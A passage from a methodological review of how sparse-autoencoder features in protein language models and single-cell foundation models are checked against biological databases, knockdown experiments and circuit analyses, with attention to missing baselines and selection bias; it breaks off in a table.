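Simon and Zou built the shuffled model by randomly rearranging the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices. They trained SAEs on its activations and repeated the whole analysis, including picking the best SAE by its Swiss-Prot matches. They tried 6 settings per layer instead of 20, which gives the baseline slightly fewer chances, but this is unlikely to matter when the count is zero.

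No feature from the shuffled model matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds were closely associated with a single type of amino acid. ESM-2 first looks up a list of 320 numbers for each amino acid. Shuffling scrambles these lists, but each type of amino acid still has its own, and enough of that information remains in later layers for an SAE to recover it. A feature that fires on every cysteine would look interpretable to anyone reading its top examples, even though the shuffled model has learned nothing.

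The baseline therefore distinguishes between structure that an SAE can get directly from the input and structure that the model learned in training. Features for kinase domains and zinc fingers appear only in the trained model. Simon and Zou note that SAEs trained on randomised language models also recover properties of the data.

Related proteins have similar sequences, so a model could match many domain labels just by recognising which family a protein belongs to. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns preserved by evolution and learn little of the underlying physics. A shuffled network can't recognise families, so outperforming it doesn't show whether the model learned physics in training or only family patterns. In *RumiFold*, most labelled features detect a protein family or domain and fire on a few residues (amino acids in the chain) of each member.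 Only about one in a hundred is specific to a kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone, a small molecule that carries electrons.

### Picking the best of 22 million scores

With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds, there are about 22 million F1 scores per layer. Some would be high by luck, especially for rare concepts, since a concept needed only 11 labelled domains to be included. To guard against this, Simon and Zou split their 50,000 proteins in half. They found every feature-concept pair with an F1 above 0.5 in the first half, scored those pairs again in the second, and counted only those that passed both times. They also selected the best SAE within the first half. They do not say which half they used to choose each pair's threshold. If they used the second, the scores would be too high, but with only five thresholds the effect should be small.

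The relatedness of the proteins is a bigger concern. Because the split is random, members of one family will often be in both halves, and a feature that detects the family will do equally well in both. Also, 11 domains from near-identical proteins are hardly 11 independent observations. The second half shows that a pairing was not a fluke of particular proteins, but the feature may still fail to detect the same function in an unfamiliar family.

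Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, measured how much this can matter for a different task. They used 275 pairs to train simple classifiers on the activations of two protein structure models to tell hazardous proteins from harmless ones. They then compared random splits with splits that keep similar sequences (at 30 percent identity) together. The scores are AUROC values, the probability that the classifier ranks a random hazardous protein above a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5.

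At an early layer of RFdiffusion3, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.59 when related proteins were kept together in the split, which removes more than half of the advantage over chance. At a later layer, a classifier using SAE features fell only from 0.88 to 0.82, and at the last layer tested in the other model, RoseTTAFold3, there was no drop. The error bars are wide because there were so few proteins. Still, the size of the problem can't be assumed, and InterPLM's matches would be more convincing with a split that keeps related proteins together.

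Testing on the held-out half already removes most of the inflation from taking a maximum. Repeating the entire search on shuffled Swiss-Prot labels would also show how many pairs pass both halves by chance, and which concepts are so common that a high F1 is easy to get.

The result would depend on how the labels were shuffled. Suppose a domain fills 250 of a protein's 300 positions. If a researcher shuffles the labels within that protein, any feature that fires in it will still have a precision of about 0.83, so a feature has to fire at the right positions to score above this baseline. If the researcher moves labels between proteins instead, a feature can score above the baseline just by firing in the right proteins.

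Earlier work on protein models often reported chance rates alongside match rates. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63 percent of a model's strongest attention weights (which control how much one position draws on another) connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. The 63 percent is the best result among many attention heads, while the 1.3 percent is the rate for arbitrary pairs of amino acids. Picking the best head probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but the matching baseline would be the best result among as many random heads.

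Labels can also be used much earlier, to train the SAE itself. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to reconstruct activations and predict annotations at the same time, assigning particular features to particular concepts. These features should match their concepts better than an ordinary SAE's features would, because matching them is one of the training objectives. A high F1 on new proteins shows that ProtSAE is a good classifier and that the activations contain the information, but not that the concept would have become a feature without the labels.

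### Features that match nothing

More than 80 percent of InterPLM's features have no Swiss-Prot match. Some may be meaningless, and others may detect something that curators haven't labelled. The second explanation is quite plausible for short functional motifs. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one of the main databases of these motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025.

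Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe features whether or not they matched a Swiss-Prot concept. They chose 1,200 features at random and gave Claude the Swiss-Prot records of 40 proteins for each, along with how strongly the feature activated on them. Claude wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict the feature's maximum activation on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72. The correlation depended very little on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

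This is good evidence that many unmatched features follow some pattern across proteins, but it doesn't show that the descriptions get the details right. Claude also had the Swiss-Prot record of each protein it made predictions for, including its name and family. If a feature fires on glycosyltransferases, which attach sugars to other molecules, a description that names the family is enough to separate high from zero activation. The description could be wrong about which amino acids matter and the correlation would still be high. Predicting from the family name alone would have been a helpful baseline.

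More recently, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reported that a system of GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in the dictionary of a much larger protein model and sorted them into 14 categories. A language model can produce a description for any feature, so this 100 percent coverage cannot be compared with the share of features that match Swiss-Prot.

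Simon and Zou also looked at apparent errors. One feature activates on a short pattern called the Nudix box, and only one of its most activated proteins lacked the Swiss-Prot label. InterPro, which combines several protein databases, lists a Nudix motif for that protein, so the feature was probably right and Swiss-Prot incomplete. Reviewers on PREreview asked whether BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have supplied the missing label. If so, the case still supports the feature's interpretation, but the SAE didn't find anything a routine search would miss.

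### The same score on a structure-prediction model

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied InterPLM's score to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. This version supplies the input to ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. They trained two types of SAE, TopK and Matryoshka, each with 20,480 features, on this model and the small one. The Matryoshka type arranges features in nested groups, so the first few must capture broad patterns by themselves.

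| | Concepts matched, of 476 | Feature-concept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, TopK | 233 | 2,461 |
| 3 billion parameters, Matryoshka | 233 | 2,677 |
| 8 million parameters, TopK | 95 | 844 |
| 8 million parameters, Matryoshka | 72 | 287 |

The larger model clearly does better, but Parsan and colleagues report no random-weight baseline and no held-out split for these counts. The larger model produces 2,560 numbers per amino acid instead of 320, which gives an SAE more input regardless of what the model has learned. The gain is greatest for domains, where coverage rises from at most 28 percent to 76 percent, compared with a rise from at most 8 percent to 16 percent for short motifs. One would expect this pattern if larger models mostly get better at recognising protein families, though other explanations are possible.

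The absolute counts are hard to compare across papers. With the same small model, InterPLM matched up to 143 concepts, while Parsan and colleagues found 72 and 95 despite using dictionaries twice as large and a longer list of concepts. InterPLM chose the best of 20 SAEs by their agreement with Swiss-Prot, which may explain part of the difference. The number of biological concepts a protein model is said to "contain" therefore depends partly on how the SAE was trained and chosen.

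Structure prediction also allows a check against laboratory measurements. Parsan and colleagues gave ESMFold only the SAE's reconstruction of the language model's last layer, then compared its predictions with 17 experimentally determined structures. The average error was 3.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.9 with the original last layer and 15.1 with no input from the language model. They had already excluded proteins that ESMFold predicts badly, which is reasonable when testing what the SAE preserves. The result shows that the features together retain the structural information, but it doesn't support the label on any individual feature.

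### Motifs, position and geometry as rival explanations

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested several explanations for each feature of the small ESM-2 model. Some explanations used labels from InterPro. Others used short sequence patterns found by MEME, a classical motif-search program, or simple rules about where in the protein a feature fires. They also trained a classifier to predict when a feature fires from the local shape of the protein's backbone and its rough amino acid composition. They sampled at most one protein from each group of similar sequences so that no large family could dominate the sample.

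For each feature and explanation, they shuffled the firing positions within each protein 100 times and corrected for testing 10,240 features. These are the shares of features at layer 4 with a significant result:

| Explanation | Features significant |
|---|---|
| Local backbone geometry | 92.8% |
| Position in the sequence | 79.2% |
| Sequence motif | 77.6% |
| InterPro label at those residues | 61.5% |
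| InterPro label anywhere on the protein | 56.8% |
| At least one of the above | 93.5% |

The 93.5 percent annotation rate is based on statistical significance, which Setlur and colleagues point out is not the same as predictive strength. They measured strength with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. Features fire on about 1 percent of residues, so a random predictor scores around 0.01, and an annotation that scores 0.05 could be highly significant but predict very little. On new proteins, 82 percent of the features with a significant geometric annotation scored below 0.3, and only 6 percent scored above 0.6.

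The test is also fairly lenient. For geometry, about 9,500 features are significant, so the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff is 0.046 and a feature can qualify by beating 97 of its 100 shuffles.

Shuffling residues one at a time also breaks up runs of neighbouring positions. Features often fire on such runs, and labels often cover them, so the two can overlap by chance more than they do in the shuffled data. Spatial autocorrelation caused the same problem for brain maps. Sliding each firing pattern along the protein as a block would preserve the runs and show how many of the 79 percent of features "explained" by position remain.

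The geometric results show how coarse database labels can be. Four features at layer 4 share the InterPro label for a particular kinase domain, but they fire on different parts of it, often with no overlap. All four could get the same domain-adjusted F1 score. The shapes come mostly from AlphaFold's predictions, however, so the comparison is partly between two neural networks. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this may be circular, and they also checked a small set of experimental structures.

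### Whether the model uses the features

Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect the model's output. They used three features that fire on the glycine at every third position in collagen-like sequences. When they raised these features at one glycine, the model also predicted glycine more strongly three positions later. As a control, they raised features that detect glycine regardless of pattern, and these affected only the position where they were raised. The control was well chosen because both groups of features respond to the same amino acid, but the test covered only a few short sequences and a very simple pattern.

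Parsan and colleagues pushed a feature associated with water-repelling amino acids in the negative direction. ESMFold then predicted a version of myoglobin, a muscle protein, with 31.5 percent more surface exposed to water. Pushing four randomly chosen features had little or no effect. Parsan and colleagues concede that simpler methods might achieve the same result.

Setlur and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They ablated 200 features across 947 proteins and measured how this changed the model's predictions of which amino acids are in contact. For many features, the associated geometric property shifted more than it did when they ablated control features that fire about as often. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and because it concerns geometric annotations, it doesn't show whether the model relies on the features that match Swiss-Prot.

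## Single-cell model features checked against pathway databases and gene knockdowns

Unlike Swiss-Prot, which labels single positions in a protein, pathway databases label whole genes. Researchers therefore usually check a single-cell model by running an enrichment test on each feature's top genes. Kendiukhov did this for more than 100,000 features in his atlas of Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT. He also compared Geneformer's features with the results of experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time, and found very little agreement.

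### The atlas and its annotation rates

Kendiukhov's pipeline uses a separate SAE for each layer of both models. The Geneformer SAEs were trained on K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT SAEs on a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells. For each feature, he used Fisher's exact test with an FDR limit of 5 percent to test the 20 genes with the highest average activation for enrichment in GO biological processes, KEGG, Reactome, TRRUST and STRING (a protein interaction database).

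| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features active on test data | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Annotated features | 43,241 | 7,595 |
| Annotation rate | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Range across layers | 45.4–58.6% | 28.7–33.9% |

Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's rate may be lower because it receives each gene's expression as a number, while Geneformer receives only a ranking. But he used different cells and different dictionary sizes for the two models, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

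GO and Reactome account for 89 percent of Geneformer's 336,067 significant feature-term pairs, and TRRUST for less than 1 percent. At layer 11, TRRUST is the top source for only 60 of the 2,583 annotated features, according to Kendiukhov's supplement. The headline rate therefore reflects almost entirely shared pathways and processes, and has little to do with which genes control which others.

About half of the features have no annotation. Kendiukhov found that 95 to 98.5 percent of these tend to fire with annotated features, in groups he calls modules. He concedes that this is weak evidence, because each layer has only 6 to 12 modules and they cover nearly every feature. Some unannotated features may track laboratory effects instead of biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a separate study of Geneformer, scGPT and a third model, found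 both technical and biological signals in the models' features.

### What 52 percent could be by chance

Kendiukhov doesn't name the background set or compare the annotation rate with that of random gene lists, co-expressed groups of genes or an untrained model. The chance rate could therefore be well above the nominal 5 percent.

In the earlier example of a cell that expresses 2,000 genes, 150 of which carry a term, a random list of 20 expressed genes has a 5.7 percent chance of including at least four that carry the term. An overlap of four is significant when the test uses the whole genome as the background, even after correction for 1,000 terms. With ten independent terms like this, 44 percent of random lists would count as annotated.

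Real terms overlap, which would lower that figure, but there may be more than ten, which would raise it. So if Kendiukhov used the whole genome as background, random lists of genes that K562 cells express might come close to his 52 percent. If he used only the genes in the model's input, this problem disappears, but co-expression would still make the test too lenient.

Training an SAE on an untrained copy of Geneformer would separately test whether some annotations come from the ranking of genes in the model's input. That ranking carries information before the model has learned anything. The SAE might find features for ranges of ranks, and genes with similar ranks across K562 cells may well share functions. Geneformer's annotation rate is highest at the first layer, at 58.6 percent, where the model has done the least computation. Kendiukhov thinks early layers represent basic molecular machinery,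 which is plausible, but some of those annotations might come from the ranking.

### SAE features against other directions

The atlas compares SAE features with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the directions along which activations vary most. Kendiukhov took the top 50 SVD axes at each layer and looked for features with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to any of them, where 1 means the same direction. Only 189 of Geneformer's 82,525 features qualified. Of those, 14.3 percent were annotated, compared with 52.5 percent of the rest. He concludes that SVD misses 99.8 percent of the features and that the model stores its biological knowledge in superposition.

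The comparison doesn't support this conclusion. A random direction in 1,152 dimensions almost never has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of 50 fixed axes, so a dictionary of random directions would also be almost entirely "invisible to SVD". The 14.3 percent is the annotation rate for the few SAE features that resemble the SVD axes, and Kendiukhov reports no enrichment test on the axes themselves. Testing the top 20 genes for each axis in the same way would give a direct comparison.

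*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* makes a more direct comparison using another single-cell model, AIDO.Cell. It reports that about 64 percent of SAE features had a significant GO annotation, compared with about 34 percent of the model's raw neurons. The SAE had 5,120 features and was trained on one layer's activations for a small dataset of immune cells from blood.

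The gene lists were probably not the same size. According to *SAEs on AIDO.Cell (2026)*, a blog post about the work, the researchers set the length of each feature's list with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ F²)² / Σ F⁴

F is the feature's average activation on a gene, and the sums run over all genes. A feature that is equally active on 25 genes and inactive on the rest has a participation ratio of 25. The median for SAE features was about 25, but some had ratios in the thousands.

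The post gives no list sizes for neurons. Unlike SAE features, neurons are rarely inactive. If a neuron's averages follow a bell curve centred on zero, its participation ratio is about a third of the number of genes, which would be thousands. It's hard to know whether this would favour features or neurons. Fisher's test can detect a slight excess in a list of thousands, but a small pathway that stands out among a neuron's top 25 genes could be lost in a list that long. Using lists of 25 genes for both features and neurons would remove the problem.

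The researchers also tried independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that separates mixed signals into statistically independent parts. When they scored each feature by its most specific GO term, ICA and the SAE scored nearly the same. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* acknowledges that the SAE therefore beats raw neurons on specificity, but not every other way of decomposing the activations. The post doesn't give an annotation rate for ICA.

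### Ablating 50 annotated features

Kendiukhov ablated 50 richly annotated features at layer 11, using 200 cells for each. For each feature, he divided the average change in output at its annotated genes by the average change at all other genes, ignoring the signs of the two averages. The ratio had a median of 2.36 and was above 2 for 30 features and above 10 for six.

He used no control features, and a ratio above 1 is likely whether or not the model uses the annotated function. A feature gets its annotation from the genes on which it fires most strongly, and ablating it directly changes the activations only where it fires, so its annotated genes will tend to change more than the average gene. A better comparison would be with genes outside the annotation on which the feature fires equally strongly.

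Averaging can also raise the ratio. If an ablation only added independent random noise to each gene's output, equally likely to be positive or negative, the median ratio with 100 annotated genes and 1,900 others would be about 4.4, because noise cancels out more completely over 1,900 genes than over 100. The chance value therefore can't be assumed to be 1, although 4.4 isn't the right baseline either, because real changes are not independent across genes.

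The highest ratios can come from very small denominators. The top feature, for cell differentiation, had a ratio of 114.5, from an average change of −0.208 at annotated genes and 0.002 elsewhere. A feature for the mitotic spindle, which separates chromosomes when a cell divides, changed its annotated genes by −2.799, 13 times as much as the top feature did. Its ratio was only 7.6 because it also changed other genes.

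When Kendiukhov repeated the experiment on scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2. He had not saved the cells' expression values, so he had to set every gene to 1.0, which he thinks weakened the effect. He may be right, but the positive result still comes from only one model.

### The knockdown test

CRISPRi is a technique that suppresses a chosen gene in living cells. Biologists have used it to knock down thousands of genes in K562 cells, one per cell, and to measure how the expression of other genes changes. Kendiukhov used 100 of these knockdowns, 48 of them of transcription factors listed in TRRUST, as follows:

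1. Run 20 cells with the knockdown through Geneformer and encode the layer 11 activations with the SAE.
2. Find the features whose activation differs from that in control cells, with an FDR below 5 percent and an effect size above 0.5.
3. If the suppressed gene is a transcription factor, use Fisher's exact test to check whether those features' top genes are enriched for its targets in TRRUST.

Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature, and the average was 2.5 features. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2 percent) passed the third step, far below Kendiukhov's target of 30 percent.

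One possible reason is that K562 cells are too uniform for an SAE to learn features for many transcription factors. To test this, he trained new SAEs on an equal mixture of K562 data and data from immune, kidney and lung cells.

| SAE training data | Layer | Transcription factors that passed, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| K562 | 11 | 3 |
| K562 and other tissues | 0 | 0 |
| K562 and other tissues | 5 | 4 |
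| K562 and other tissues | 11 | 5 |
| K562 and other tissues | 17 | 1 |

The best result was 5 of 48, or 10.4 percent. None of those five had passed with the K562 SAE, and the three that had passed with it now failed. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not in the SAE's training data.

He gives no significance threshold for the third step, so it's hard to say how many transcription factors should pass by chance. If each had a 5 percent chance of passing by chance, an average of 2.4 would pass. Three or more would pass 43 percent of the time, and five or more 9 percent. The four multi-tissue results average 2.5, so on this assumption they show no sign of regulatory knowledge. If he corrected for multiple testing, chance passes would be much rarer and even three could be meaningful.

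The choice of background genes also affects significance here. Suppose a transcription factor has 11 targets, about the average in TRRUST. With a background of 20,000 genes, a list of 20 genes has a 1.1 percent chance of including at least one target, so a single shared gene would be significant without correction. With a background of 2,000 genes that includes all 11 targets, the chance is 10 percent, and one shared gene would not be significant.

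Kendiukhov could estimate the chance rate by repeatedly pairing each transcription factor's responding features with another factor's targets. The 92 percent detection rate also needs a null comparison. Twenty cells contain about 40,000 gene positions, and if the test treats these as independent, differences between cells could look like effects of the knockdown. Comparing random groups of 20 control cells with the other controls would show how often this happens.

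### What a failure would mean

Geneformer could encode regulatory relationships and still have a low pass rate. The model receives cells in which the knockdown has already changed the expression of other genes, so the test measures how features respond to those changes, not whether the model can predict them. TRRUST also combines evidence from many cell types, and some of its links may not operate in K562 cells. If the genes whose expression changed after a knockdown are not enriched for TRRUST targets, the responding features probably won't be either.

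A positive control would apply the third step to the genes that changed in the real cells. If most of the 48 transcription factors passed, Geneformer's result of 3 would be a clear failure. If only a few did, the test could not distinguish a model with regulatory knowledge from one without it.

There are also good reasons for a model to do well on pathways and badly on regulation. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* describes how Geneformer learns by recovering genes hidden from a cell's ranked list. Knowing which genes tend to be active together helps with this task, but the model doesn't necessarily need to know why they are. Suppose a transcription factor turns on two genes that work in the same pathway. The model can use either gene to predict the other without representing the transcription factor. A feature that groups the two genes would match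 the pathway but contain no information about what controls them.

Transcription factors are also hard to study from expression data because a cell can activate one by chemically modifying the protein, without changing the expression of its gene. The targets of one transcription factor may belong to many pathways, so a feature that represents one pathway well could contain only a few of those targets.

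The transcription factor test is also harder to pass. A feature counts as annotated if it matches any of thousands of terms, while a transcription factor passes only if the responding features match its own list of targets. The fall from 52 to 6 percent therefore doesn't measure the difference between what Geneformer encodes about pathways and about regulation.

### Gene networks from attention

Before researchers applied SAEs to these models, some tried to read gene networks from attention weights. They reasoned that if a model gives gene A a high attention weight when it processes gene B, A might regulate B. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this idea with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests.

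For each knockdown, he scored every other gene by the attention between it and the suppressed gene, then used AUROC to measure how well the scores distinguished genes whose expression changed from genes whose expression did not. He compared attention with the correlation between the two genes' expression, and with three simple properties of the other gene: its average expression, its variance across cells, and its dropout rate (how often its measured expression is zero).

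Those three properties did much better than attention, even though they are the same whichever gene the experimenter suppresses and so contain no information about which gene regulates which.

| | K562 cells | RPE1 cells (from the retina) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
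| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

A gene that varies a lot between cells is likely to change after many different knockdowns, which may explain why variance does so well. A score that ignores the suppressed gene reaches an AUROC of 0.88, so 0.70 is not the moderate evidence for a gene network that it seems to be when compared with 0.5.

The RPE1 results show why the last row is needed. Attention clearly beats correlation there but adds almost nothing to the gene properties, so its lead over correlation doesn't show that the model has learned regulation that correlation misses. Kendiukhov also matched each changed gene with five unchanged genes that had similar expression, variance and dropout rates, and attention's AUROC in RPE1 cells then fell to 0.568.

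Attention partly agrees with TRRUST, especially in later layers. In K562 cells the AUROC was 0.66, but it fell to 0.54 after Kendiukhov removed what expression properties could predict. In a separate analysis that corrected for how similarly two genes are expressed, layer 15 kept 97 percent of its agreement with TRRUST. These results suggest that the agreement comes more from properties of individual genes than from co-expression, despite the paper's title.

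TRRUST may also be a poor reference for some tissues. In brain data, attention had an AUROC of 0.524 against curated regulatory databases, while two algorithms designed to infer gene networks scored 0.523 and 0.526. Kendiukhov notes that such uniformly poor results may reflect the limits of the evaluation. He also acknowledges having no decisive positive control to show that his tests can recover known regulation.

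Kendiukhov's ablation of attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights, is less convincing. Ablating the 50 heads that best matched TRRUST barely changed the AUROC, from 0.704 to 0.701, while ablating 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. He concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

But 0.704 is the score he reports for attention at layer 13. If he also used layer 13 to score the ablated model, removing heads in later layers could not have changed the score, because the model computes those layers afterwards. The heads that match TRRUST best tend to be in late layers, while the random heads come from the whole network, so this alone could produce the pattern he found. It would also explain why ablating every head in layer 14 gave exactly the baseline score. A fairer control would draw the random heads from the same layers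 as the TRRUST-matched ones and measure the effect on the model's final output.

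## Circuits traced from annotated features

A feature's top genes may suggest what the feature is about, but not how the model uses it. A circuit is a claim about that use, and researchers can compare its edges with outside knowledge by checking whether the features each edge connects concern related biology.

Kendiukhov traced causal circuits through Geneformer and scGPT, starting from the most heavily annotated features in each layer. About 53 percent of the edges he could check joined features that shared at least one annotation term, which he calls biological coherence. But a feature with many terms is more likely to share one with any other feature, whether or not the model connects them.

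### How the tracing works

Kendiukhov ablated each source feature much as in his atlas, but he added only the resulting change in the SAE's reconstruction to the activations, instead of replacing them with the reconstruction. This keeps the SAE's reconstruction error from affecting the result. He then encoded the original and altered activations at each later layer and recorded the change in every feature there.

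He repeated this for 200 cells. He kept an edge if the average change was more than half its standard deviation across cells (a Cohen's d above 0.5) and more than 70 percent of cells changed in the same direction.

He chose the source features by scoring every feature on its number of significant annotation terms, giving more weight to terms with smaller p-values, and taking the top 30 at each source layer. His main Geneformer analysis used four source layers, or 120 features in total. It produced 52,116 edges, of which 31,176 had annotations at both ends. The shared-term rate, the share of those annotated edges whose two ends have at least one term in common, was 52.9 percent (16,507 of 31,176).

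He repeated the analysis with other cells and SAEs. The last column shows how often ablating the source lowered the target's activation instead of raising it.

| Model | Cells | SAE training data | Source features | Shared-term rate | Edges that lower the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 | 120 | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 and other tissues | 90 | 68.8% | about 80% |
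| Geneformer | Immune, kidney and lung | K562 and other tissues | 90 | 68.5% | 89.4% |
| scGPT | Immune, kidney and lung | Immune, kidney and lung | 90 | 53.0% | 65.5% |

These rates may not cover every edge that passed the thresholds. For scGPT, the edge counts for the three source layers add up to 102,547, but the final graph has only 31,380. Keeping at most 50 edges from each source feature to each later layer would leave no more than 31,500. That is close enough to the final count that Kendiukhov may have applied such a limit, though he doesn't mention one. If he did, the shared-term rate probably describes each feature's strongest edges.

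### The missing baseline

Kendiukhov gives no chance rate for the 52.9 percent. He notes that the two models have almost the same rate despite their different designs, and suggests that it reflects how biological knowledge is organised. He writes that about half of all causally interacting feature pairs share an annotation because databases arrange their terms in hierarchies. But if the structure of the databases explains the figure, pairs of features with no edge between them might share terms about as often, and the rate would then be weak evidence about the model.

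His comparison of cell types raises the same doubt. With the same SAEs, the mixed-tissue cells gave 75 edges per feature from layer 0 to layer 5, compared with 236 for the K562 cells, and the effects were weaker. Yet the shared-term rate fell only from 68.8 to 68.5 percent. He concludes that coherence is a property of the SAE's dictionary and not of the cells, which seems right. But if the rate barely changes when most of the edges disappear, it may not depend much on which edges the model has.

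The rise from 52.9 to 68.8 percent with the multi-tissue SAEs is also hard to interpret. Kendiukhov thinks these SAEs separate biological programs more cleanly, but the rate would also rise if each of their features had more terms.

Kendiukhov later used a different definition of "related" and got a much lower figure. He labelled features with GO processes and counted two processes as linked in known biology if they shared at least three genes. Of 37,088 edges with a label at both ends, only 19.5 percent joined linked processes. He treats the other 80.5 percent as candidate discoveries, so the same edge could count as coherent by one measure and novel by the other. Some of the novel pairs look doubtful. For example, he lists "Golgi organization" and "ER stress response" as sharing 43 genes, which should make the link known by his definition, unless he counted the genes some other way.

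The 19.5 percent figure is some evidence in his favour. The circuits involve 1,126 processes, which form about 633,000 possible pairs, and his reference graph has 14,021 links. Even if all the links were among those processes, a random pair would be linked only 2.2 percent of the time. Processes with many genes have more links and probably label more features, so the rate expected by chance is higher than 2.2 percent, but it could well be below 19.5 percent.

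### Chosen and scored on the same property

Annotation-selection bias is the distortion that arises when researchers choose features for study because they are annotated. It has two separate effects here.

One limitation is that the shared-term rate doesn't cover unannotated features. The study used only annotated features as sources, and the rate ignores any edge whose target has no annotation. Those edges make up 20,940 of the 52,116 in the main analysis, or 40 percent, and they might be as important to the model as the rest.

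The other effect is that agreement rises, because Kendiukhov selected features for having many terms and then scored their edges by whether the two ends share a term. Suppose a database has 2,000 terms, all equally common and independent of one another, and a target feature has 8 of them. If the source has s terms, the probability that they share at least one by chance is about:

1 − (1 − s / 2,000)⁸

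| Terms on the source feature | Chance of sharing at least one term |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3% |
| 40 | 15% |
| 80 | 28% |
| 150 | 46% |

A match is about 15 times as likely for a source with 150 terms as for one with 8, even if the model computes the same thing. Both term counts are realistic. The annotated Geneformer features in Kendiukhov's atlas average just under 8 terms each. One of the selected sources, a layer 0 feature labelled "nervous system development", shares 142 terms with one of its targets, so it has at least that many.

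The 46 percent comes from an example, and the chance rate in the real data could be higher or lower. Annotated targets don't all have 8 terms. If half have 1 and half have 15, the average is still 8, but the chance of a match with the 150-term source falls to 38 percent. Some terms are also much more common than others, which can raise the rate. A source with ten terms that each occur on 5 percent of targets has a 40 percent chance of a match, if the terms are independent. The example shows only that a rate near 50 percent needn't be surprising for features chosen this way.

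Chance alone does not explain very large overlaps. In the example, two features with 150 terms each would share about 11 by chance, far fewer than 142. But real terms are not independent, because the same few genes can be listed under many of them. The proteasome, the complex that breaks down unwanted proteins, takes part in many processes, so databases list its genes under many pathways. Two features with several proteasome genes among their top 20 could share dozens of terms for that reason alone.

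This may have happened with the "nervous system development" feature. Its targets include features for protein breakdown, and the terms it shares with them include the proteasome system, immune signalling and neurodegeneration. Kendiukhov interprets these edges as a link between neuron development and protein quality control, which biologists know from diseases such as Alzheimer's. But the cells came from a leukaemia, and a simpler possibility is that the feature fires on proteasome genes and got its name from one of the many pathways that contain them. Looking at its top genes would show which explanation is right.

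He selected his worked examples by annotation twice, first by choosing source features for their annotations and then by ranking circuits by the number of shared terms. That ranking will favour features with long lists of terms. He examined about 200 circuits by hand, and this feature is the source in 7 of the 10 Geneformer circuits with the most shared terms.

### A null for the shared-term rate

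A suitable null would keep each feature's annotations and shuffle only which sources connect to which targets. Researchers could do this with degree-preserving randomisation, swapping targets only between edges that end in the same layer, and then compare the real shared-term rate with the rates in the shuffled circuits. Each feature would keep its number of edges and all its terms, so common terms, nested terms and groups of terms that come from the same genes would raise the shuffled rate as much as the real one. Only the excess over the shuffled rate could then count as evidence for the edges.

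An even simpler baseline is the fraction of annotated non-targets at the same layer that share a term with the source. Neither calculation requires rerunning the model. Kendiukhov has released his feature catalogues and circuit code, so other researchers could do both.

The excess can't be large for some hubs, which are features with unusually many edges. One scGPT feature at layer 4, for cutting ribosomal RNA, affects 6,494 of the roughly 14,300 live features in the seven later layers. Its targets are 45 percent of those features, so they will look much like the layers as a whole.

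The shuffle corrects for the number of terms, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for ordinary features. To test that, researchers would need to trace randomly chosen features and apply the same shuffle to their edges. Suppose the selected features had a shared-term rate of 53 percent against a shuffled rate of 46, and random features had 10 percent against 3. The selection would then explain the high headline figure, but edges would be informative in both groups, since each rate is 7 points above its shuffled rate. If the excess appeared only for the selected features, the finding wouldn't generalise to the rest of the dictionary.

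Even a real excess could have a simple explanation. Each layer of these models adds its output to the activations it receives, so information about a gene tends to persist in later layers. Ablating a feature directly affects only the genes where it fires, so the later features most likely to respond are those that fire on the same genes. Features with the same top genes will share annotations. In scGPT, 16 of the top 50 circuits run from a single proteasome feature at layer 0 to proteasome features at later layers. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that the model tracks protein breakdown throughout its computation, but it could just be that information about the same genes persists from layer to layer.

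Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs whose top genes overlap equally. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability of biological*, a later essay from the same research programme, proposes matched controls of this general kind. They would account for the possibility that a feature matches a pathway because the pathway's genes are highly expressed, well annotated or frequent in the training data.

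### Overlap with co-activation

Kendiukhov also compared his causal edges with co-activation edges, which link features that are active together more often than their separate firing rates predict. At layers 5, 11 and 17, 91 to 95 percent of the features targeted by causal edges were also targets of co-activation edges. He says the overlap validates both methods.

Nearly every feature is a co-activation target, however. The last column uses the number of live features at each layer in Kendiukhov's atlas.

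| Layer | Causal targets that are also co-activation targets | All live features that are co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|
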